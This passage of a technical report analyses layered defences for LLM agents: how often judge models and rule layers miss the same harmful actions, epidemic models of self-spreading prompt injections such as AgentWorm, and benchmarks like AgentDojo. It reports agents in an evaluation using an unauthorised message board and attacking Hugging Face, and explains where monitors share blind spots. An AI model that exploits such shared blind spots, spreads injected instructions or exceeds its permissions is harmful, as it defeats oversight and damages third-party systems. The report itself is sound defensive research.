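The floor is 1 when the layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as the rates diverge. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus. For a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions, the floor is between 1.83 and 1.88 with any of the judges. Its actual scores with them were 1.91 to 1.97, which looks like near-independence but is also close to complete overlap.

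The other pairs show the same split. If a "review" verdict also counts as a miss, every pair of judges is worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rule layer paired with any one judge is worth between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together are worth 1.65. On the two collections where Yang tested a judge from another company, DeepSeek, pairing it with any one of the four was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that models from different companies still share errors.

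The evidence for the split comes mainly from the pooled data. The rule pairs also scored higher within each collection, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

Yang then tried to show that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Before the calculation, Yang set the criterion that a miss by one layer should change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four rule-judge pairs met it. Three of them had too little data to meet it even if the measured odds had not changed at all. All four pairs passed a second criterion, a correlation below 0.30, but so did two judges that clearly failed together, so Yang rejected that criterion as too weak. The experiment detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but it didn't establish that they are independent.

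### What an added layer contributes

Developers usually report how accurate a check is by itself. Yang compared this figure with what each check added to a group of three judges, measured as the number of harmful actions it caught that all three missed. The totals below add up the results for all four possible groups of three from the four judges, so they can count an action more than once. A "review" counts as a miss.

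| Added check | Its own miss rate | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The fourth judge was slightly more accurate than the basic rule layer but added about a quarter as much to the group of checks. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the group. Nearly all the actions they newly caught were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The pattern list missed most harmful actions but caught a few that the judges had missed. A check helps the group only when it catches actions that the other checks miss, and its own miss rate doesn't show which actions it catches.

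The number of equivalent layers can mislead a designer too. In the collection where the cloud rules helped most, adding them lowered the number for the rule layer and Haiku from 2.03 to 1.81, although the pair still missed the same two actions. The rule layer now caught more of the actions that Haiku already caught, so Haiku also missed a larger fraction of the actions that the rule layer still missed. A designer who chose layers by this number alone might reject rules that did not weaken the stack's ability to catch attacks.

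### Difficulty and shared weaknesses

Two judges may miss the same action because they share a weakness, such as trust in a certain kind of wording. They may also miss it because the action is hard for any judge to recognise. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that judges A and B miss action i, and suppose that on any given action they err independently. Across all actions,

P(both miss) = average of aᵢbᵢ = (average of aᵢ)(average of bᵢ) + Cov(a, b).

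The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the actions that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. For example, suppose 21% of harmful actions are hard, and each judge misses half of these and none of the others. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all harmful actions, and both miss 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5.25%. These are almost exactly the rates that Yang measured for Haiku and Opus, even though the judges in this example err independently on every action. Yang cites Eckhardt and Lee, who showed in 1985 that variation in difficulty is enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

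This could also explain the rule layer's results. If the actions its patterns miss are no harder for a judge than other actions, the covariance is near zero and the combined miss rate is roughly the product of the separate miss rates.

To separate an action's difficulty from a weakness the two judges shared, Yang scored each action by the fraction of layers that missed it, excluding the judges being compared. Yang then calculated how much of the judges' excess joint failure this score accounted for. The result depended on which layers were used for the score and on how "review" was counted.

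| Layers used to score difficulty | "Review" counts as caught | "Review" counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The rule layer's misses are weak evidence of which actions are hard for judges, so including them makes the score a weaker measure of difficulty. The data don't show which layers the score should include. Whatever the score leaves unexplained can't be attributed to a shared weakness, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it.

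Yang also tested whether encoded or otherwise disguised commands were more likely than ordinary ones to defeat two judges at once. They did so less often, but no pair of judges jointly missed more than three disguised commands, so the test can rule out only a strong effect.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

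Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 inputs on which more than one program failed. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

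The researchers found out why by reading the source code. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a line. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and every input that made the second program fail also made the first fail. Yang couldn't identify a shared mistake in the language models this way.

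Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone and lead different programmers to make the same errors. They also suggest that testing tends to remove unusual errors and leave the common ones. They caution that their result comes from one problem and fairly short programs, and doesn't show that running several versions is useless.

Direct measurement also becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If each of two checks missed one attack in 10,000, independence would predict one joint miss in 100 million attacks. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 300 million independent tests with no joint miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failure for software that must be extremely reliable.

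### A baseline with no defence

Yang compares the judges with an earlier stack of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) put these defences around a single model, Vicuna-7B, in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. The defences are two text filters, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a guard model that classifies requests, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a program that has the model answer several altered copies of a request. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated attacker searched separately for a prompt that would get past each defence.

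The study summarised the overlap with φ, the correlation between two lists of successes and failures, which is 0 for independent lists and 1 for identical ones. Its first version reported values between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs it could measure, and attributed the correlation to the model that all the defences surround. The values for Yang's pairs of judges fall in the same range, at 0.33 to 0.60 when "review" counts as a miss.

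In a revised version, Alotaibi and colleagues added a baseline by running the attack three times against the model with no defence. The results of these runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620. The 15 pairs of defences that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest exceeds the baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differ by up to 0.094. The attack tends to succeed on the same requests whatever defence is present, so these correlations are not evidence that any two defences share a weakness. Differences in how easily the undefended model answers each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

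In tests on identical prompts, one filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both passed along the model's own answers, blocking none of the 800 prompts. A correlation of 1 would normally mean that the two defences share every weakness. An experimenter can detect when defences block nothing by including the undefended model in the comparison.

The researchers also attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the attacker succeeded on 57.3% of requests. When they attacked the same six defences separately, all six failed on 47.3% of requests. This direct count doesn't rely on assuming independence, but it still underestimated how often attacks on the stack succeeded.

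Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions among the layers, but randomness in the attack may explain much of it. Suppose that two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Both then succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of requests. Three of the four pairs of defences they attacked had measured overlaps of 65% to 67%, although these defences barely reduced the attack's success. Counting only the requests on which several separate searches succeed therefore gives a lower figure than a single search would, even if the defences do nothing.

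The evidence for interactions is better on harmless requests, because these involve no search. Of the 100 requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven defences when each was tested separately. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that every defence had let through alone.

### Escalation to a human

The judges in Yang's experiment could answer "review", which passes the decision to a human. Whether this counts as a catch depends on what happens next. If the email assistant holds a payment of 900 euros until its user approves it, a review can stop the theft, but not if the payment goes ahead when nobody answers or the user approves everything. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reported every result twice, once counting reviews as catches and once not.

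GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the rule layer for 3 and the other judges for between 2 and 17. Five conclusions changed when reviews counted as misses:

- GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, so it no longer stood out as the most accurate judge.
- Its errors, which had seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges, were about as correlated as theirs were with one another.
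- Yang made 12 comparisons between a rule layer with a judge and a pair of judges. The advantage of the rule layer was statistically significant in all 12, up from 6.
- The number of actions that GPT-5.5 caught after the three Claude models had missed them fell from 21 to 13.
- The apparent advantage of pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model, rather than pairing two Claude models, shrank by about half.

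In every case, counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that deferred most often. If a test records only whether a check "caught" an action, readers can't tell whether reviews were counted as catches.

### The model that answered

Yang sent the actions to the Claude judges in batches and recorded which model version answered each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the recorded version name was the only sign of the change.

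The substitution affected the three collections unequally. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so the change of model could have caused differences between collections. Yang had planned to keep only the actions judged by the more common version if this happened, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. The main analysis therefore kept all 560, and a separate analysis split them by version. Together, the rule layer and Opus were worth 1.83 layers with the newer version and 2.26 with the older one, so the rule layer looked close to independent of both versions.

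A repeat of the experiment with fixed model versions also showed the split between rule pairs and judge pairs, but individual miss rates changed considerably. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions in the repeat, while Sonnet 5 missed 95 in the main experiment. Yang attributes most of this difference to the model version, although the two runs also delivered the tasks differently.

The information a judge receives also affects how many harmful actions it misses. Many actions came with a human-written description, which often named the threat. A judge that reads such a description may repeat the label instead of recognising the attack, so Yang hid the descriptions in the main analysis. In a separate test on one collection, DeepSeek missed seven harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them, counting reviews as misses.

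### Where the test attacks come from

All of Yang's results describe attacks written in advance. They do not cover the most important threat to a stack, an attacker who studies the checks and revises an action until it passes all of them. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on deceiving the judge. A score near 2 therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who looks for failures the layers share.

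The rule layer's miss rate also depended heavily on the test collection. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections, but the developers had used one to tune the rules and had added rules after failures on the other. On a third collection from the same project, which covered cloud services and other areas the default rules didn't target, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. At that rate, even if the two layers fail independently, the rule layer lets through about half of the harmful actions the other layer misses.

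On RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky code from another team, the rule layer missed 431 of 558 cases and the three judges Yang tested missed between 336 and 407, with reviews counted as misses. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their failures were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-independence in the main experiment may therefore not hold for attacks that are difficult for most of the layers.

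Yang's third collection has another possible bias, because its author used a language model to construct the cases. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that attacks written by one language model may share stylistic features that make them easier for another model to detect than attacks written by people. They used Grok 4.7 to write 1,000 test messages for detectors based on two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Choosing a different model family kept the detectors from classifying their own writing, but it didn't remove features that language models have in common. They didn't measure the size of this effect. That would require a matching set of attacks written by people.

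The wording of the messages also affected how much each layer seemed to add. Gosmar and Dahl combined the models with four text rules, which caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 harder ones. Gemma 4 caught all the easy attacks by itself, so the rules caught nothing it had missed, and they added 27 false alarms. Qwen3 raised alarms less readily, and the rules together with a check on patterns of behaviour caught 59 attacks that it had missed. But an attack's difficulty rating largely reflected whether it contained the phrases that the rules search for, so the rules' failure on harder attacks, and therefore their lack of benefit to Gemma 4, was partly a result of the test's design.

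## Simulated populations and epidemic models of spreading attacks

Some injected messages make the agent that reads them send copies to other agents. If an email assistant follows such a message, it forwards the text to people in its address book, and their assistants may do the same. The damage depends on how often agents follow the message and how many other agents each hijacked agent reaches. Researchers estimate this spread with models of infectious disease and simulated populations of agents.

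### The susceptible-infected-susceptible model

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, an agent is either susceptible (clean but open to attack) or infected (holding the attacker's text and passing it on). Clean-up, such as a reset by the owner, makes an infected agent susceptible again.

Let i be the infected share of the population, k the number of agents that each infected agent contacts per cycle, s the probability that a contact infects a clean agent, and g the share of infections that owners clear per cycle. The basic model assumes uniform mixing, in which any agent is equally likely to contact any other. A share 1 − i of contacts therefore reaches clean agents, and in each cycle

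change in i = k s i (1 − i) − g i.

An infection lasts 1/g cycles on average. The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in an otherwise clean population before its owner cleans it up:

R = k s / g.

The outbreak threshold is R = 1. An attack dies out when R is below 1, because each infection produces less than one new infection on average. When R is above 1, the infected share i grows until new infections and clean-ups balance, at i = 1 − 1/R.

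Suppose an infected email assistant writes to two others a day, 10% of recipients obey the message and become infected, and owners clear 5% of infections a day. Early in the outbreak, each infected assistant infects an average of R = 2 × 0.1/0.05 = 4 others, and the infected share eventually settles at 75%. If each infected assistant writes to only two others every five days, R falls to 0.8 and the attack dies out, even though 10% of recipients still obey.

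An attack with R above 1 can also die out by chance while few agents carry it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates this risk for agents that trade on financial markets. It uses a success rate of 10.7%, which Claude Opus 4.6 had in a prompt injection test called LivePI. At that rate, an infected agent must reach ten others before it is expected to infect more than one. If it reaches 20, the probability of an outbreak is 85%. To check this figure, let q be the probability that the chain from one agent dies out. Each of the 20 contacts must either fail or start a chain that itself dies out, so

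q = (1 − 0.107 + 0.107q)²⁰,

and the solution below 1 is about 0.15.

On a forum where every agent reads every post, each agent's contacts are all the other agents, so a group of 11 gives each agent 10 contacts, which is above the threshold. However, the 10.7% measures how often an agent obeys an injection, and an agent that obeys may still fail to pass on a working copy.

### Two simulated populations from 2024

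*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads text and images. Each agent had an album of recent images and a short chat history. In every round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers optimised one image so that agents would tend to pick it and produce a chosen harmful sentence. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the optimised image out of its album.

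Every agent therefore met one random partner per round and could meet anyone in the population. Only the agent asking the question could pass on the image, so an infected agent could infect another in about half the rounds. With β as the probability of infection in such a chat and γ as the probability of recovery per round,

change in i = βi(1 − i)/2 − γi.

The outbreak threshold is β = 2γ, and above it the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ makes the infection die out, but Gu and colleagues left open how to build one.

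Above the threshold, the time needed to infect a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population. Gu and colleagues calculate that, if exposure always causes infection and agents never recover, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds longer than infecting a million. They treat time as continuous, so the number of infected agents initially grows by a factor of about 1.65 per round. If time is instead divided into discrete rounds, the factor is 1.5 and the extra time is about 17 rounds.

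In the run with a million agents, almost all produced the harmful sentence within 31 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums instead of one. Starting from one agent would have taken roughly 17 more rounds at the same early growth rate. Only the runs with 256 and 1,024 agents directly tested the claim that a single infected agent is enough.

The formula treats β and γ as separate constants, but the size of the agents' image albums could change both. Cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the spread, because agents lost the attacker's image sooner. But six images sometimes produced faster spread than ten, because agents picked the attacker's image less often from a fuller album. In some failed attacks with weaker images, the image kept spreading but the agents stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, so counting only harmful sentences would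 have made the infection seem to be disappearing.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text instead of images. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o, in which random pairs held a short conversation each turn. One agent began with the attacker's instructions in place of its own. The infection reached every agent in 4.7 turns on average in the town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in the town of 50.

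Lee and Tiwari point out that the larger towns needed fewer turns per inhabitant, and suggest that infection spreads more efficiently in them. Ordinary epidemic growth produces the same pattern. If the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first, a town five times as large needs only a few more turns, so it needs fewer per inhabitant.

The result also depended on what the agents remembered. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. The model rated the attacker's text 1.94 out of 10 on average, and the infection died out after three turns. When the text also manipulated the rating, it scored 10 and the infection spread through the town. The pattern of contacts was the same in both cases, so measuring the contact rate alone would not have shown whether an outbreak was possible.

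### Trials with unmodified agent software

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and connect to messaging services. They ran several unmodified copies on one computer, each with its own settings, and linked them with a program that stood in for the messaging services. They counted an attack as successful only if it persisted in the agent's settings, carried out its harmful action after a restart, and passed itself on when the agent handled a routine request.

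The experiment had 2,250 trials, with 50 for each combination of five language models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on Minimax-M2.5.

In 90 further runs, Zhang and colleagues let the attack pass from agent to agent for up to five hops. The average chain was between 3.0 and 4.8 hops long, depending on the route. Chains were shortest when each agent had to write out the attack itself, because the wording gradually weakened. The runs stopped at five hops, so they don't show how much further the longest chains would have gone.

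OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that runs tools in a temporary container. No attack succeeded with the sandbox on. This follows from the design, because the attack needs a change to the agent's settings to last beyond the session, and the sandbox discards any such change when the session ends. The test confirms that the sandbox does this in the version used, but it doesn't cover attacks that escape the container. None of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub enabled the sandbox. These files are not a random sample of running agents, but they are evidence against assuming that owners have switched it on.

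Blocking shell commands also reduced overall success to zero, but only by stopping the harmful action. The attack still persisted in 75% of trials and passed itself on in 70%, close to the rates without any defence. An epidemic model that used the overall success rate would predict no spread even though the attack was still spreading.

### The projection to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then used an SIS model to project how an attack would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Only one of the model's inputs came from their trials.

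| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success per contact | 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model | Measured on the isolated host |
| Population | 40,000 | The OpenClaw project's count of active copies |
| Contacts per infected agent per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Pattern of contact | Uniform mixing | Assumed |
| Infections cleared per cycle | 5%, or 50% in a second scenario | Assumed |

The model converts the rates per cycle into continuous ones. When nearly all agents are clean, new infections multiply the infected number by 1 + ks in one cycle, which corresponds to a continuous rate b. Clean-up multiplies it by 1 − g, which corresponds to a rate c:

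b = ln(1 + ks) and c = −ln(1 − g).

The infected share settles at 1 − c/b if b is greater than c, and otherwise falls to zero. For the most resistant model, s = 0.40. With five contacts and 5% clean-up,

b = ln(1 + 5 × 0.40) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099
c = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051
infected share = 1 − 0.051/1.099 ≈ 95%.

With 50% clean-up, c is about 0.693 and the infected share is about 37%. For the most compliant model, with s = 0.84, the shares are about 97% and 58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean-up alone can't prevent an ecosystem-wide compromise.

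### What happens at other contact rates

The following figures are this report's calculations, not results from *AgentWorm*. They use the same formula and the same success rate of 0.40, but different contact rates.

| Contacts per cycle | Infected share with 5% clean-up | Infected share with 50% clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 12% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% |
| 1 | 85% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0% |
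| 0.2 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

The threshold is where b equals c, which gives

k = g / ((1 − g)s).

At 5% clean-up, the threshold is 0.05/(0.95 × 0.40), or about 0.13. If an infected agent makes fewer than 0.13 effective contacts per cycle, about one every eight cycles, the same attack dies out. At 50% clean-up, the threshold is 2.5 contacts. The conclusion about clean-up therefore holds for five contacts per cycle but not for two.

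Zhang and colleagues also varied the contact rate, using the average success rate of 63%. With 50% clean-up, the attack died out at one contact but persisted at two or more contacts. One contact was the lowest rate they plotted, so their curves for 5% clean-up never reach the threshold.

The projected share also depends on what counts as a contact. In the trials, an infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, with up to eight conversational turns in each. The first attempt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 agents only 22% of the time. If a contact in real use is a single attempt, the projected share with five contacts and 50% clean-up falls from 37% to about 7%. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real use, because ordinary messages would dilute the attack and people might notice it.

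The 40% figure is also too low in one respect, because it counts only trials in which the harmful action ran, and an agent can spread the attack without running it. Kimi-K2.5 agents passed the attack on in 55% of trials. Using that rate lowers the threshold at 5% clean-up to about 0.10 contacts.

The outcome depends on whom the agents contact as well as on their average number of contacts. Suppose the 40,000 agents belong to closed teams of six and each agent writes to its five teammates every cycle. The contact rate is five, as in the projection, but an infection that starts with one agent can reach only that agent's team, or 0.015% of the population. Under uniform mixing, each agent instead contacts five agents chosen anew from the whole population every cycle.

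Contacts may also change during an attack. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that many tests fix the participants and their connections for the whole run. Deployed systems may create new agents, reroute messages and revoke permissions while they operate. A contact rate measured before an attack may therefore be too high or too low once the attack begins.

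### Infection through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the reproduction number, instead of assuming it, by tracking who infected whom in a simulation of OpenClaw assistants. The assistants never contact one another, but their users exchange files and ask their own assistants to read, write or edit them. An infected file leads an assistant to keep the attacker's text in its memory and, with help from a server the attacker runs, to include that text in files it writes later.

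The largest simulations had 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three infected files at the start. The researchers ran three such populations with each of four models. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The average fell below 1 later, as few clean assistants remained. In the *AgentWorm* projection with 5% clean-up, the corresponding ratio b/c is between 21 and 32. This gap shows how far an assumed contact pattern can be from a simulated one, but it does not refute the projection, because the attacks and populations differ.

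The main limit on spread was how often assistants encountered infected files. In the main tests, with populations of 3 to 12 assistants, a file read by a clean assistant was infected 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Assistants that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time. In the larger populations, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, rather than exponentially at first, as they would under uniform mixing.

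The most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. Chance alone would produce part of this unevenness. If every infected assistant had the same tendency to infect others, averaging 0.9 infections with Poisson variation, about 41% would infect nobody and the top 20% would cause about 53% of transmissions. The remaining unevenness is consistent with the researchers' observation that each of the three largest spreaders wrote the most widely read files in its run.

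The infection also persisted in files outside the assistants. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and the chains of infection it started accounted for 22 of that run's 30 infections. Resetting an assistant's memory would not remove such a file, so the assistant could be infected again. The SIS formula in *AgentWorm* does not include infected files, so it may overstate the benefit of clean-up for attacks that spread through them.

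The researchers still chose the contact pattern by scheduling who would read and write which file. Their reproduction numbers therefore combine measured behaviour of language models with a scripted exchange of files. The number could be much lower in a company whose employees rarely share documents, and higher in one with a document that everybody opens.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. An automated search took 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread among assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of its cost. At that point the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs, and rates against Luna had been similarly low at the same stage. A model's measured value of s therefore applies to a particular attack and search budget, and more searching may raise it.

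### An epidemic model with unmeasured parameters

Agents may also pass on harmful plans without an outside attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models this with three processes. An agent occasionally adopts an unsafe plan by itself, other agents adopt the plan when they encounter it, and later some agents correct themselves while operators isolate others.

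If d is the average number of agents to which an unsafe agent hands its plan before it recovers, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the plan, then

R = d q.

When a population has different types of agents, the model uses a table K of the average number of agents of each type that an infected agent of a given type infects. The reproduction number is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually grow from one generation to the next. If an email assistant infects an average of 0.5 other email assistants and 2 accounting agents, and an accounting agent infects 0.5 of each type, the eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(2 × 0.5) = 1.5. The two types together can therefore sustain an outbreak, but testing each type separately would miss this because each agent infects only 0.5 others of its own type on average.

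Wu, Ying and colleagues say their experiment measures how often a recipient carries out harm after receiving an unsafe history, but not how often agents start a harmful plan in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure contact rates, recovery rates or R, which they say require experiments with a monitored group of agents. The paper therefore doesn't estimate how many agents would end up infected, unlike the *AgentWorm* projection.

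The experiment used 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical messages. Each model went through every scenario once in each of three conditions:

- It received a legitimate task.
- It received a harmful request directly.
- It received a history in which an agent had already begun to carry out the same harmful request, followed by the instruction to continue.

The researchers generated the histories using a version of Qwen with weakened refusals. Each history ended with a harmful tool call that had not yet run. A log outside the agent's control recorded whether the new agent ran that call or another harmful one. The main results cover four models whose services could accept the unfinished call in its original form.

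| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

For every model, the unsafe history raised the rate of harm over the direct request, by 5 to 45 percentage points. For Qwen, two scenarios became harmful and one became safe, a difference that could easily be chance. For DeepSeek, nine became harmful and none became safe.

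Much of the effect seems to depend on the unfinished tool call. When the researchers cut the histories short, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 shortened cases, but it never completed a safe alternative either. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. If an epidemic model counted these 60 cases as recoveries, its recovery rate would not be based on observed recoveries.

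Each test had only one handoff, so no outbreak could occur. If the harm rates of 40% to 95% were also the rates at which agents adopted and passed on a plan, an outbreak would require each unsafe agent to hand its plan to about 1.1 to 2.5 others before it recovered. This calculation is the author's own, and its assumption is uncertain because an agent might perform a harmful action without telling others, or repeat a harmful plan without acting on it. An agent might also trust an inserted history of its own task more than a message from another agent.

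The low rates on normal tasks don't show that unsafe plans rarely arise. The 20 tests produced no harm, but the scenarios were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would be 13.9%. A much lower rate could still matter in a large population. If one session in 10,000 produced an unsafe plan, independently of the others, 10,000 sessions would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

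The paper's separate audit found usable links between some test runs that were supposed to be isolated, but it didn't test whether an unsafe plan would spread through them.

### Comparing the models with deployed agents

The closest published counts from real systems come from an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety research organisations, cited by Wu, Ying and colleagues. The investigation covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts don't give a reproduction number. The agents were in an evaluation, but they reached a real company's systems.

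The 700 participants are 58% of the agents on the board. This happens to equal the infected share in one *AgentWorm* scenario, which has a success rate of 84%, five contacts per cycle and 50% clean-up. The same formula gives 58% with about 0.15 contacts per cycle and 5% clean-up, so the final share alone can't show which set of values is right. It also isn't clear that an SIS model describes the incident. Wu, Ying and colleagues caution that the agents may have found the board independently or received common inputs, instead of learning about it from one another.

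Other reports measure exposure to attacks or show that attacks exist. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. This count doesn't show how many agents read the posts, obeyed them or passed them on. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls.

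To measure R among deployed agents, operators would need to record which agent read which message, what it did next and when it recovered. They would also need a comparison with agents that have the same tasks and inputs but can't reach one another. Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to test whether interaction caused a failure. If just as many agents misbehave when they can't reach one another, the number of misbehaving agents is not evidence of contagion.

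## Language-model agents tested in synthetic workplaces

An epidemic model needs an estimate of how often agents obey an injected instruction. Researchers usually measure this in a synthetic workplace, where a working agent does office tasks with simulated tools and invented data, some of which contains attacks. Unlike prototypes, these tests include the language model, so they can check assumptions about its behaviour. The measured attack success rate depends on who wrote the attacks and how the test scores them, as well as on the agent.

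### How AgentDojo works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024, a year before some of them presented CaMeL. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, a bank, a travel service, and a chat workspace with web pages. Each setting has a list of user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and a list of injected goals, which are things an attacker might want. A run combines one of each:

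1. The test program loads the invented data and places the attacker's text where the agent will read it, for example in an email.
2. The agent receives the user task and calls tools until it finishes. The tools are ordinary functions that read and change the stored data, so a payment alters the account history that the agent sees later.
3. A scoring program checks whether the agent completed the user task and whether it reached the injected goal.

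Peters-Gill and colleagues list the number of tasks and goals in each setting. Multiplying them gives the number of possible combinations.

| Setting | User tasks | Injected goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The office setting accounts for 59% of the combinations, so an overall success rate mostly reflects attacks on email, calendars and files. The 949 combinations are also not independent tests, because they reuse the same 97 tasks and 35 goals.

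ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model in place of working tools. The model reads each tool call and writes a reply that the real tool might have given, so a tester can try an agent with a new tool without programming the tool. However, nothing forces the replies to be consistent. If an email assistant deletes a message in AgentDojo, the message is gone from the stored mailbox, but a model that imitates a mailbox may list it again two steps later. An agent's apparent mistake may then be a reasonable response to contradictory replies.

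### CaMeL with its policies on and off

The original evaluation of CaMeL in 2025 used AgentDojo. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. It completed somewhat fewer tasks than those defences did. Two injections succeeded, and both recurred in tests of other systems.

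In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models and compared it with an agent they wrote in LLMbda. They sorted the 144 combinations into two groups. In 97, the attack needs a tool call that should never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment in a plan to summarise recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan could contain everything the attack needs. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded among the runs that finished.

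| Agent | Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks the plan should exclude | Successful attacks the plan could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |
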